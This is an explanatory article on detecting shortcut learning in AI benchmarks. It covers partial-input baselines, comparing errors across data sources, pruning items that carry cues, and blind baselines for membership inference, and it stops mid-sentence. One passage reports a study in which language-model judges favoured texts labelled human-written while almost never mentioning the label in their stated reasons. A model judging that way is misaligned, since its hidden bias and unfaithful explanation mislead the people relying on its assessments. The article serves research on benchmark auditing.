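# Detecting shortcut learning in AI benchmarks through split-source error analysis

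## What a benchmark shortcut is, and why the source of the data matters

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. Shortcut learning happens when a system gets its score by relying on a surface pattern in the items instead of the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. One way to find such patterns is to group the items by source and compare a model's mistakes across groups.

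Classifiers trained on one widely used collection of real and fake news routinely reach about 99% accuracy, which is surprising because checking a claim usually takes evidence from outside the text. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, traced the score to how the collection was assembled. All 21,417 real articles came from one news agency, Reuters, and the 23,481 fake ones came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The agency's name appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Deleting the name and the duplicate articles only lowered F1, a score that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, from 0.9935 to 0.9814. The two groups still differed in house style, with attribution phrases in one and image credits in the other. Verma also tested the trained classifiers on LIAR, a separate set of short political statements rated by fact-checkers.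 None of them matched the accuracy of a rule that calls every statement true. LIAR's items are far shorter than news articles, so the change in length may explain some of that failure.

In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed the same problem in a horse. Clever Hans was famous in Germany for tapping out answers to arithmetic questions with his hoof, but Pfungst found that he was reacting to small changes in the questioner's posture. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not.

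### The terms

Each benchmark item has a label, the answer that counts as correct. The intended capability is what the benchmark is meant to measure, which here is judging whether an article is true. A cue is a surface feature, such as the agency's name, that helps a model predict the label without that capability. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a cue in place of the intended capability.

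The source of an item is where it came from, such as a dataset, hospital, website, pool of annotators or text generator. Prevalence is the share of a source's items that carry the positive label, which usually marks the thing to be detected. If "fake" is the positive label, Reuters has a prevalence of 0 and the flagged outlets have a prevalence of 1, so a model can label every article correctly by recognising its publisher. Smaller differences in prevalence also help a model, as when a pneumonia detector recognises which hospital took an X-ray.

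AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1. Verma's best word-counting classifier had an AUC of 0.9995 on unseen articles from its own collection. On LIAR, the three classifiers tested had AUCs between 0.54 and 0.57.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the starting point for most work on the subject, defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. A rule that fits the training examples but fails on new examples from the same pool has overfitted, and an ordinary test set catches it. A shortcut passes that test but fails on systematically different data, where the intended solution still works. In the paper's toy example, stars always appear at the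 top right or bottom left of the picture, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A model could tell them apart by shape, position or the number of white pixels. A simple network learned position, and could only guess once position stopped being informative.

A later survey by David Steinmann and colleagues, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), defines a shortcut by what the model relies on. Once someone has decided which input features are relevant to the task, any correlation between the label and another feature is spurious. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. This definition is probably more useful for auditing a benchmark, because a model can rely on an irrelevant feature that happens to work on every test anyone has tried.

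The survey also distinguishes cues that exist in the world from cues that sampling introduces. Waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, so the background of a photograph would predict the type of bird even in a perfect sample. A photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of collection. Such accidents tend to differ by source, because each source has its own file formats and collection practices, whereas a cue that comes from the world may well appear in every source. The source is therefore a good place to start looking for accidental cues.

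Researchers have not settled on one formal definition, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes. One disagreement that matters in practice is whether a perfect correlation can be spurious. In Steinmann's survey it can be, while Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, require a spurious attribute to occur with more than one label. The news collection supports the survey's definition. Its real articles carry two subject headings and its fake ones carry six others, so a classifier that sees only the heading scores 100%. The stricter definition would exclude this cue only because it predicts the label perfectly.

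We can call a cue a shortcut only if someone has said what the benchmark is for. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (Swelam, Küken and colleagues, 2026) traced the 128 datasets of a standard archive for time-series classification back to their origins. Three of them reuse recordings from a study of how to detect bleeding in pigs, but the archive labels each recording by which of 52 pigs produced it. Features that identify an individual pig would be a cue to remove when building a bleeding detector, but they are what a classifier needs for the archive's task.

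### Three claims that need different evidence

Discussions of shortcuts often conflate three claims: that a benchmark contains a usable cue, that a particular model uses it, and that this use changes what the score means. The first claim can be true without the second, and the second without the third.

Predicting the labels from a cue alone is enough to show that the cue is usable. In a sample of 250 images per class from one image corpus, *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) found that all the real images had one JPEG compression table and all the synthetic images had a different one, so the file header alone separates the classes. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on only the image dimensions, file size and compression settings of children's chest X-rays, which is called a partial-input baseline. In cross-validation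 on the training images, it detected pneumonia with a balanced accuracy of 0.992, where chance is 0.5. They add that this does not prove that any particular neural network uses the file cue. A network that receives only resized pixels, for example, has no access to the file size.

To show that a model uses a cue, an experimenter has to change the cue, keep the rest of the item as fixed as possible, and see whether the model's output changes. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, did this with detectors trained on GenImage, a benchmark that stores real photographs as JPEG files and generated images as uncompressed PNG files. When they compressed the generated images, the detectors classified them as real. This result alone is weak evidence that the detectors were using compression as a cue, because compression might also destroy the traces a generator leaves. So they also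 compressed real photographs that had been stored without compression. One detector's accuracy on these photographs rose from 80% to 95% with light compression and to 100% with heavy compression. Real photographs have no generator traces to lose, so the compression itself made the detector more likely to classify them as real.

A cue can also be present in a benchmark but have little effect on results. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, used 1,500 images from GenImage to test detection scores that involve no training on the benchmark. The format difference was present in these images, but re-encoding every image in the same way changed overall AUC by at most 0.01.

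Whether a cue changes the meaning of a score depends on what people want to conclude from the score. Researchers can test this by scoring the models again with the cue removed or reversed and checking whether the conclusion still holds. *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test of how well language models understand online discussions, includes a version without the four answer options. Accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points on this version, and some of that drop must come from the loss of lucky guesses, but the ranking of the 18 models stayed the same. The multiple-choice score therefore somewhat overstates the share of questions a model can answer without the options, but readers can still use it to choose between these models.

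In Verma's results, by contrast, DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, beat the best word-counting classifier on the ordinary test but did clearly worse on articles with subject headings absent from training. On those articles, its average precision (a ranking score that suits rare positives) was 0.871, against 0.948 for the word-counting classifier. Anyone who chose by the benchmark score would have picked the worse model for unfamiliar material.

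### Why a random split cannot reveal a shortcut

The standard procedure is to shuffle a dataset, train on one part and test on the rest. Shuffling gives both parts the same mix of everything, cues included. Call the share of items on which a cue points to the right label its agreement rate, and imagine two sources of equal size, with agreement rates of 95% and 55%. A model that follows the cue and nothing else has the same expected accuracy on both sides of a random split:

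0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.75

The match between training and test is, in a narrow sense, successful generalisation. When the same predictions are scored separately by source, the 75% splits into 95% and 55%. A gap like that is a reason to look for a cue, though one source could also have harder items. If the agreement rate were 95% in both sources, splitting by source would show no gap.

No publisher in the news collection has both true and false articles, so a rule based on the publisher could fit the data as well as a rule based on truth, and more data of the same kind does not help. As Verma argues, training favours whichever rule is easier to extract, and recognising a publisher's house style is much easier than checking facts.

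Validation data drawn from the training pool also fail to reveal shortcuts. In Verma's test on new subject headings, DistilBERT had a validation F1 of 0.9995 and a test F1 of 0.26. This drop overstates the loss in performance, because only 12% of the test articles were fake, compared with 46% in the ordinary split, and the decision threshold no longer suited them. With the proportions matched, F1 was 0.69, still far below the validation score.

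In the X-ray study, the classifier that scored 0.992 from file properties in cross-validation scored 0.496 on the benchmark's official test images. Those images differ from the training pool in some undocumented way. A classifier could tell the two sets apart with an AUC of 0.697, compared with 0.542 for a split that Vangala and colleagues made within the training pool. Researchers who merge the official parts and reshuffle them lose the comparison that exposes the file cue. Two published studies evaluated models on data merged this way and reported accuracies of 93.7% and 98.8%, but those figures don't show how much the file cue contributed.

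A non-random split works only if it divides the data by the variable that the cue depends on. Verma also trained on older articles and tested on newer ones, but average precision hardly changed (0.9995 to 0.9964), presumably because publishers kept their house styles. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recommends keeping all rows from the same natural unit, such as a magazine, court or company, on one side of the split, and never dividing the data by random row. It also treats a near-perfect AUC as a sign of leakage. In its caption data, an AUC of 0.996 fell to 0.730 after both classes received the same presentation.

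Following the rule requires a record of where each item came from, but datasets often don't have one. Swelam and colleagues found that 65 of their 128 datasets lacked the information needed to check whether training and test data shared subjects or recording sessions.

### Models trained on the benchmark and models only tested on it

A model trained on a benchmark's own data can learn a shortcut from it. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector of AI-generated photographs in marketplace reviews. Their real photographs were WebP files and their synthetic ones were JPEGs. The detector's area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.9999 to 0.7254 when they re-encoded the synthetic test images as WebP. The scores of five public detectors not trained on this corpus changed by at most 0.07. This suggests that re-encoding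 did not ruin the images and that the drop came from what the detector had learned from its training data. The evidence is limited because the five public detectors already performed poorly on these photographs.

If a general language model is only tested on a benchmark, the cue matters when it happens to trigger a habit from the model's earlier training. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), for example, two language models chose the better of two texts, each preceded by a sentence stating its origin. Both models favoured texts labelled as human-written over texts labelled as machine-written, and almost never mentioned the label when they gave their reasons.

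Results from multiple-choice tests are harder to interpret. *BenchMarker* (2026) looks for flawed items by giving strong language models the answer options without the question. Models score much higher on items that can be solved this way, but slightly lower on the items that the toolkit counts as containing shortcuts. It therefore matters how a model answers without the question, because it can pick the odd one out with no knowledge of the subject but may need a good deal of knowledge to infer the question from the options.

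The tests a researcher can run depend on whether the model was trained on the benchmark. If it was, the researcher can withhold a source from training, or remove the cue and retrain. With a finished general model, the researcher can mostly only edit the items or compare the model's errors across sources.

"Split-source error analysis" is a descriptive label for a family of practices that different fields developed under different names, not a single established method. Time-series researchers group recordings by subject, text researchers hold out publishers or topics, and researchers who study image detectors report a separate score for each generator. Zhou and Wang scored one detector this way. Its pooled AUC was 0.692, but its AUC on individual generators ranged from 0.931 down to 0.408, which is worse than guessing.

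## Predicting the label without doing the task

The easiest way to test for a cue is to hide the part of each item that the task depends on, train a simple classifier on what is left, and see how much better it does than guessing. The X-ray classifier trained only on file properties was a test of this kind. The method needs no record of where the items came from and no access to the models evaluated on the benchmark.

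The classic results date from 2018 and concern natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The label should not be predictable from the hypothesis alone. But crowd workers had written the hypotheses in the large datasets, one per label for each premise, and they fell into habits. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled about 67% of the SNLI dataset and 53% of MultiNLI correctly, where guessing gets roughly a third. Negation and vague wording each went with particular labels. Workers probably used negation in contradictions because adding "not" is a quick way to write one.

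Adam Poliak and colleagues ran the same test on ten inference datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). On six of them, the classifier that saw only hypotheses did significantly better than always giving the most common label.

### Running the test

1. Decide what the intended capability requires and remove it from every item. For inference this is the premise, for a quiz it is the question, and for a visual benchmark it is the image.
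2. Turn the remainder into features. These can be a few hand-picked counts, every word and word pair in the text, or the internal representations of a language model.
3. Divide the items into groups called folds, usually five. Train on four folds, predict the labels in the fifth, and rotate until every item has a prediction from a classifier that never saw its label. This procedure is cross-validation.
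4. Keep items that belong together, such as two answers to the same question, in the same fold. Otherwise the classifier can score well by recognising something specific to that group.
5. Compare the result with the score from always giving the most common label, or use AUC, which doesn't depend on how common each label is. To rule out luck, shuffle the labels, repeat the procedure many times, and see how often shuffled labels score as well.

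The choice of classifier affects what a good score means. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) applied logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to produce a probability, to the words and word pairs in multiple-choice prompts, and this classifier predicted the correct labels in several language-model benchmarks. A classifier this simple cannot learn the capabilities those benchmarks are meant to measure, so its successes must come from cues in the wording. A large language model would find more patterns, but its score might also reflect knowledge of the subject.

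### Six surface features on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions. Models could game its original multiple-choice format by picking the odd one out, so in 2025 its developers released a version that pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, audited the 790 pairs of the new version. They discarded the questions and described each of the 1,580 answers by six features:

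- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how much it hedges, with words such as "probably"
- how many words it has
- the average length of its words
- the ratio of distinct words to all words

Logistic regression on these features classified 68.9% of the answers correctly, with an AUC of 0.715, in five-fold cross-validation that kept both answers of a pair in the same fold. When the researchers randomly swapped the labels within pairs, the AUC averaged 0.497 with a standard deviation of 0.017, so chance does not explain the result.

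Most of the signal came from negation. The word "no" appears in 195 correct answers and 49 incorrect ones, and "nothing" appears in 61 correct answers and none of the incorrect ones. Without the two negation features, the AUC fell to 0.592. Many of the questions ask about things that don't exist or don't happen, so a negative answer is often legitimately correct, as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge.

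The crude features are an advantage here because a language model that is given only the answers can still do much of what TruthfulQA is meant to measure. For example, "You grow watermelons in your stomach" is false whatever the question was.

*BenchMarker* tries to account for models inferring the missing question. Its language models solved 83% of the TruthfulQA items without the question, but only 6% of items remained after the toolkit excluded those where the models had also inferred the question.

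The 6% probably underestimates how many items contain a usable cue, so the gap between it and the audit's result is smaller than it looks. BenchMarker clears an item whenever the models can reconstruct the question, even if the answer's wording also gives away the label. The six-feature classifier cannot reconstruct a question, so any accuracy above chance comes from wording.

Namjoo and colleagues applied the same six features to 13 other benchmarks. The largest leak was in HaluEval QA, which tests whether a model can tell accurate answers from invented ones, where the AUC was 0.973. The invented answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, and without the length features the AUC dropped to 0.544. In HaluBench, a later benchmark, 10,000 of the 14,900 items were copied from HaluEval QA, and the AUC on those items was 0.971. MedHallu, a medical counterpart, had an AUC of 0.821. Length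 explains only part of that, since word count alone gave 0.710. The AUCs for BoolQ and PIQA were barely above chance, at 0.525 and 0.509.

These results also show that accuracy can mislead when one label is much more common than the other, as in SelfCheckGPT. The classifier was more accurate there (72.7%) than on TruthfulQA (68.9%), but its AUC was only 0.580, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that SelfCheckGPT is the worse benchmark.

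### Pruning the pairs that carry the cue

The audit comes with a repair. An algorithm called Audit-Prune deletes pairs until the six-feature classifier stops working, while trying to keep as many pairs as possible. It scores each pair by how strongly the pair reinforces the pattern that the classifier relies on. For each feature f, let g_f be the correct answer's value minus the incorrect answer's value, in standard deviations, and let β_f be the classifier's weight on that feature. The score is

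b = Σ |β_f| × |g_f|

where the sum includes only features on which the pair leans the same way as the dataset as a whole.

Suppose correct answers have more negations and more words on average, and the classifier weights negations at 0.6 and words at 0.2. If the correct answer in a pair is 1.5 standard deviations higher on negations but 0.5 lower on words, only the negations count, because the difference in words runs against the average. The score is then 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. If the correct answer were instead 0.5 higher on words, the score would be 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.0.

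The algorithm removes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier, recomputes the cross-validated AUC, and repeats until the AUC is at or below a chosen threshold. It then goes back through the deleted pairs and restores each one that doesn't push the AUC above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.53, it restored 89 pairs and ended with 476 of the original 790. The classifier's AUC on these 476 pairs was 0.528, and its accuracy was 52.2%.

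Refitting after every removal was necessary. When the researchers fixed the order of removal at the start, the AUC never went below 0.583. They also tried AFLite, an older filter that deletes the examples a classifier most easily predicts from a neural network's representation of the text. The AUC with AFLite was still 0.603 at 476 pairs, presumably because the filter also deletes pairs that are easy for other reasons.

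The algorithm chose the pairs to produce the 0.528, so that figure is not an independent check. Pruning reduced the cue but also changed the mix of topics, so the smaller benchmark tests somewhat different knowledge. It kept only 1 of 10 politics questions and 3 of 16 nutrition questions, compared with all 9 in the "subjective" category.

### What the stable ranking implies

If some models exploited the cues much more than others, deleting the worst pairs should have changed the order of the models. Namjoo and colleagues ranked 14 open-weight models on the full benchmark and on the 476 pairs left after pruning. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.915. Random subsets of 476 pairs had an average correlation of 0.961 with the full benchmark, and 8% of them fell below 0.915. Pruning therefore changed the ranking slightly more than a typical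 random deletion, but not by enough to rule out chance.

Models can keep the same ranking on a clean benchmark even if they were using the cues on the original. Suppose one model scores 80% and another 70%, and each gets ten of those points from the cue. On a clean benchmark they would score 70% and 60%, in the same order. A stable ranking is therefore evidence against large differences in how much the models gain from the cue, but it provides almost no information about the size of the gain.

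Two features of the comparison also make the rankings more likely to agree. The retained pairs make up 60% of the full benchmark, so the two rankings share most of their data. The 14 models also range from distilgpt2, a very small early model, to Qwen2.5-14B, so even a sizeable cue might not change their order. Comparing closely matched models would be a more sensitive test.

*BenchMarker* found the same thing with stronger models. Removing items with shortcuts from its 12 benchmarks left the ranking of ten models unchanged, and so did removing the same number of items at random. But removing items with two or more writing errors, such as unclear questions or implausible wrong options, moved some models by up to two places.

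Better evidence comes from systems trained on TruthfulQA. Namjoo's team trained classifiers on representations from nine pretrained language models and tested them on 131 new pairs with the cues reversed, so that the false answers had the negations, hedges and extra words. The classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer in only 26.7% of pairs when trained on the full benchmark, but in 45.0% when trained on the pruned version. Training on a random subset of the same size gave 24.2%, so the amount of training data does not explain the gain. Pruning significantly improved five of the nine classifiers on the reversed pairs and did not significantly change any of them on 131 naturally written pairs.

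This shows that a classifier can learn the cue by training on TruthfulQA, but not that a general model tested on TruthfulQA relies on it. The 45.0% score is still below the 50% expected from guessing, so either the pruning was incomplete or the reversed items were misleading in some other way.

### Training on the test set

Many visual benchmarks are similarly vulnerable, because a model may be able to answer a question about an image without using the image. The usual check is a blind test, in which researchers give a trained model only the question. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, argue that this test detects only what the model has already learned and misses patterns that a model could learn from the benchmark.

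They instead cross-validate within the test set. They divide the questions into five folds, fine-tune Qwen2-7B, a text-only language model, on the questions and answers in four of them, and score it on the fifth. The improvement over the model's score before fine-tuning measures what it learned from regularities in the benchmark. The title is deliberately provocative. The procedure is an audit for designers to run before releasing a benchmark, and no model that will later be evaluated should be trained this way.

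| Benchmark | Text-only score before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VSI-Bench (spatial questions about videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (2D and 3D image questions) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar (questions chosen to require the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME (general video questions) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU (questions needing expert knowledge) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

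The gains are largest on the two benchmarks whose designers generated questions from templates. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". CV-Bench has 64 questions that ask whether a pile of books or another object is closer, and the books are the right answer in 60 of them.

MMMU shows why the subtraction is useful. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, but fine-tuning on the other questions added almost nothing, so GPT-4o's success probably came from knowledge it already had. This conclusion depends a little on the scoring rule. The table's MMMU scores are the average probability that the model gives to the right option, and by plain accuracy fine-tuning added 5.4 points. Questions that can be answered without the image are still a poor test of vision, but rebalancing the answers would not fix them.

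The VSI-Bench patterns affect models trained on similar data. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 questions from the same templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so the model could make most of its apparent progress in spatial understanding without the video.

The method also scores how predictable each question is, and these scores can guide which questions to delete. For VSI-Bench, Brown's team got their best result from hand-written rules for each type of question, which removed 54% of the benchmark. The fine-tuned model's blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with video fell only from 57.1 to 48.7. This widened the gap between them from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas deleting the same share of questions at random left it at 12.4. An automatic version of the pruning widened the gap to between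 14.1 and 14.7 points. As with TruthfulQA, the mix of questions changed. The rules removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, so the team released the result as a separate benchmark.

### Repairs can introduce new flaws

Deleting items changes what a benchmark covers, and rewriting them can make them worse. *BenchMarker* compared some well-known multiple-choice benchmarks with their revised versions. MMLU-Pro is a harder revision of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, with extra wrong options written by language models. Average accuracy fell from 79% to 63%, as its designers intended. But the share of items with implausible wrong options rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%, so some of the added difficulty comes from flawed questions. For example, in one question about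 the change in an element's atomic number, the right answer is "zero" and a new option marked wrong is "does not change".

Filtering the commonsense test HellaSwag to create GoldenSwag reduced the share of items with several correct answers from 18% to 4%, and the share whose options differed noticeably in length from 52% to 43%. But the share with grammatical mismatches between question and options rose from 68% to 79%.

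Asking a language model to do the repair did not solve the problem. In the BenchMarker study, three models rewrote a set of TruthfulQA items using a list of the writing errors detected in each. The share of items with two or more errors fell from 97% to 64–68%, but 56–68% of the rewritten items contained a new error. These figures come from language-model judges that agree only moderately with human annotators on writing errors, so the smaller differences may be unreliable. Because a repair can introduce new errors, the whole audit should be rerun afterward, including the checks that the original benchmark passed.

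### Blind baselines for membership inference

A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. People use these attacks to look for copyrighted material or leaked test questions. An attack works by querying the trained model, so the model is the part to withhold here. Without it, nobody should be able to do better than guessing.

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested this on eight published evaluation datasets. Developers rarely set aside a random sample of their training data, so the builders of these datasets had collected "members" and "non-members" separately. WikiMIA, for example, takes its members from Wikipedia event pages written before 2017 and its non-members from pages written after the start of 2023, so the age of the text reveals the label.

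The simplest baseline extracts every date in a text and predicts "member" if none is later than 2022. At a 5% false alarm rate, it caught 52.3% of the members. The best published attack on WikiMIA, which had access to the model, caught 43.2%. A classifier that only counted words caught 94.7%.

Blind baselines matched or beat the best reported attack on all eight datasets, though some margins were tiny. On one set of Wikipedia snippets, the baseline had an AUC of 0.799 and the best attack 0.796. Another dataset compared scientific preprints from two consecutive months to remove the effect of time. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the baseline caught 2.7% of members and the best attack 2.5%. Vocabulary changed even within a month. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as February's to mention GPT-4 or carry the marker of one conference's submission deadline.

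One of the eight results depends on how the researchers formed the folds. On a dataset of book excerpts, the word-counting classifier had an AUC of 0.914 and the best attack had 0.880. When Das and colleagues kept each author's books on the same side of the split, the classifier's AUC fell to 0.803, because part of its lead had come from recognising authors and their characters. That is still far above chance (0.5), so the dataset remains flawed, but the classifier no longer beat the attack.

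These results don't prove that the published attacks rely on dates or vocabulary, since an attack could detect real traces of training and still score lower than a word counter. The scores don't show which is happening. Das's team recommends evaluating attacks on models whose developers published a random split between training and test data, such as those trained on the Pile, a text collection.

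### Ranking recorded attributes

A partial-input baseline combines everything the classifier found into one score. When a dataset has metadata, an auditor can also ask which attribute is most likely to be a shortcut. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a procedure that ranks attributes on two scales.

Utility measures how much an attribute A reveals about the label Y. It is their mutual information,

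utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. For a sense of scale, take two equally common labels and an attribute with two values. If the attribute matches the label 90% of the time, the mutual information is 0.53 bits. At 63% it is only 0.05 bits. G-AUDIT also adjusts its values for chance and for the number of categories, so they are only roughly comparable with these.

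An attribute can be informative but harmless if it can't be inferred from the model's input. To measure this detectability, the auditor trains a network to predict the attribute from the image or text, using cross-validation, and calculates the mutual information between the predicted and true values.

Sometimes the label affects the item's appearance, as a disease affects a scan. If cancer is more common in older patients, a network could predict age by detecting cancer, without finding any other sign of age. In such cases, G-AUDIT trains a separate network on the items with each label. When the item's content determines the label instead, splitting by label could create a false association, so G-AUDIT skips this step.

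Drenkow and colleagues ran the audit on a public collection of 25,331 skin-lesion images labelled malignant or benign:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Anatomical location | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

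The year and the image dimensions rank far above the patient attributes that fairness audits usually examine. The networks saw only images resized to the same dimensions, so they must have inferred the original size from other traces, probably of the camera or clinic the images came from.

Even utilities of around 0.05, like those in the table, can correspond to a drop in AUC of about 0.2. The researchers measured this by adding an artificial mark to the images, setting how often it agreed with the label during training, and reversing that relationship at test time. The drop is close to a worst case, since the mark was perfectly visible and the reversal was complete.

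G-AUDIT can rank only attributes that someone recorded. A legitimate medical sign would also score high on both scales, so an expert in the field has to decide which of the top-ranked attributes are flaws.

### From a usable cue to a model's behaviour

A successful partial-input baseline shows that a cue exists, but a particular model may not use it. Work on the inference datasets shows how hard it is to establish whether a model does. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) took models trained on complete MultiNLI items and removed the premise at test time. Three pretrained language models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, scored between 35.2% and 35.5%, about the same as the 35.4% from always giving the most common label. An older recurrent network scored 45.2%. The paper concludes that the older network had exploited the cue and the newer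 models had not.

A model that has never seen an item with a missing premise may default to one answer, regardless of how it handles normal items. Its answers without the premise may therefore not show whether it normally uses the premise. *Identity or Evidence?* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for AI agents in the life sciences, makes the related point that deleting evidence cannot by itself establish that a model used its content.

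Swapping evidence between items is a better test than removing it, because every item still looks complete. In *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, Shao (2026) keeps each question and label fixed, substitutes another item's evidence, and measures the fall in accuracy. On SNLI, accuracy with the wrong premises fell by 37 percentage points for BERT and by 26 to 30 for three other pretrained models. It did not fall for a simple word-based classifier, whose result alone would suggest that the premises are irrelevant. One of the three other pretrained models was still right 59.8% of the time when given only the hypothesis. SNLI hypotheses therefore contain a strong cue to the label, but good models still depend on the premise and may well use both.

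Shao also built an artificial dataset to show the opposite risk, that a screen for metadata cues can miss a problem. Metadata alone recovered 64% of the full system's accuracy, barely more than always guessing the most common label would, so the screen would have raised little concern. Yet swapping the evidence had no effect. Shao found no natural benchmark with this pattern, so the result doesn't indicate how often the screen misses such problems.

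A failed baseline is weak evidence that a dataset has no shortcuts, because it shows only that one classifier found little in one set of features. The six surface features reached an AUC of 0.591 on SNLI, even though a classifier with access to the words had predicted many of its labels in 2018. The low AUC on the pruned TruthfulQA also applies only to those six features, and a richer classifier might still separate the correct answers from the incorrect ones.

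A classifier that is given only part of each item cannot detect some cues. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), by Shi Feng and colleagues, is the standard reference for this problem. If every correct answer in a quiz repeats a word from its question and no incorrect answer does, a rule that checks for a shared word would get every item right, even though the questions and the answers could each look perfectly balanced on their own. To catch this cue, an auditor has to give the classifier a crude summary of both parts together, such as the number of words they share.

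## Comparing a model's errors from one source to another

Researchers can check whether a model relies on a cue by looking at which items it gets wrong. A model that relies on the cue should make more mistakes where the cue points to the wrong label, and do worse on sources where that happens often. This comparison requires only the model's answers and a record of each item's source.

### Building the error table

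1. Record the source and label of every item, along with surface features that might be cues, such as length, file format or negation.
2. For each cue, decide which label it points to, preferably from data other than the test items. An item is cue-consistent if following the cue gives the right answer and cue-conflicting if it gives the wrong one.
3. Calculate each source's agreement rate, which is its share of cue-consistent items.
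4. Count the errors for every combination of source, label and cue.
5. Check whether errors gather on the cue-conflicting items, and whether accuracy follows the agreement rate from source to source.

As an invented example, suppose two clinics each supply 2,000 photographs of skin lesions, half of them malignant. A ruler appears more often beside malignant lesions, so it is a cue for malignancy. A model makes these errors:

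| Clinic and label | Ruler in the photograph | No ruler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, malignant | 135 of 900 wrong | 65 of 100 wrong |
| A, benign | 65 of 100 wrong | 135 of 900 wrong |
| B, malignant | 90 of 600 wrong | 260 of 400 wrong |
| B, benign | 260 of 400 wrong | 90 of 600 wrong |

The cue-conflicting items are malignant lesions without a ruler and benign lesions with one. At both clinics, the model misclassifies 65% of these but only 15% of the others. Its overall accuracy is 80% at clinic A, where the agreement rate is 90%, and 65% at clinic B, where the agreement rate is 60%.

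Splitting by label helps rule out the possibility that the model simply calls too many lesions malignant. Such a model would make most of its errors on benign lesions, with or without a ruler. Here the column with the high error rate changes with the label, which suggests that the model is relying on the ruler.

### Estimating how much a model relies on the cue

A simple model of behaviour turns this table into an estimate. Suppose a classifier follows the cue with probability L and otherwise answers correctly with probability a. When it follows the cue, it is right as often as the cue is, so if q(s) is the agreement rate in source s,

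accuracy(s) = L × q(s) + (1 − L) × a

The last term is the same in every source. Subtracting one source's accuracy from another's removes it, which leaves

L = (difference in accuracy) / (difference in q)

The numbers in the table come from L = 0.5 and a = 0.7. Accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.80 at clinic A and 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65 at clinic B. Someone who knew only the accuracies and agreement rates could recover L by dividing the difference in accuracy by the difference in agreement rate, 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5. With more than two sources, L is the slope of a line fitted to accuracy against q.

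This is only an illustration, because a real network doesn't switch between two strategies at random. It probably combines the cue with everything else in the item, so L only roughly summarizes how strongly accuracy depends on the agreement rate.

Benchmark designers can also choose the agreement rate. CueDial, the benchmark in *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026), asks yes/no questions about images from six datasets and controls what proportion of the questions are misleading. One of its cues is the surrounding scene. For each type of object, the designers list the five other types most strongly associated with it. A question about an absent object counts as misleading if at least two of those five are in the image, such as a question about a knife when the image shows a plate and a fork but no knife. CueDial includes 40 models' answers to every question, so other researchers can recalculate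 accuracy at different proportions of misleading questions.

### When one source is harder than another

The formula assumes that a is the same in every source, which is often false. Suppose a model ignores the ruler, so L = 0, but its accuracy is 0.8 at clinic A and 0.7 at clinic B because clinic A takes sharper photographs. The formula gives 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33, as if the model followed the ruler a third of the time.

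If a differs between the clinics, the formula returns

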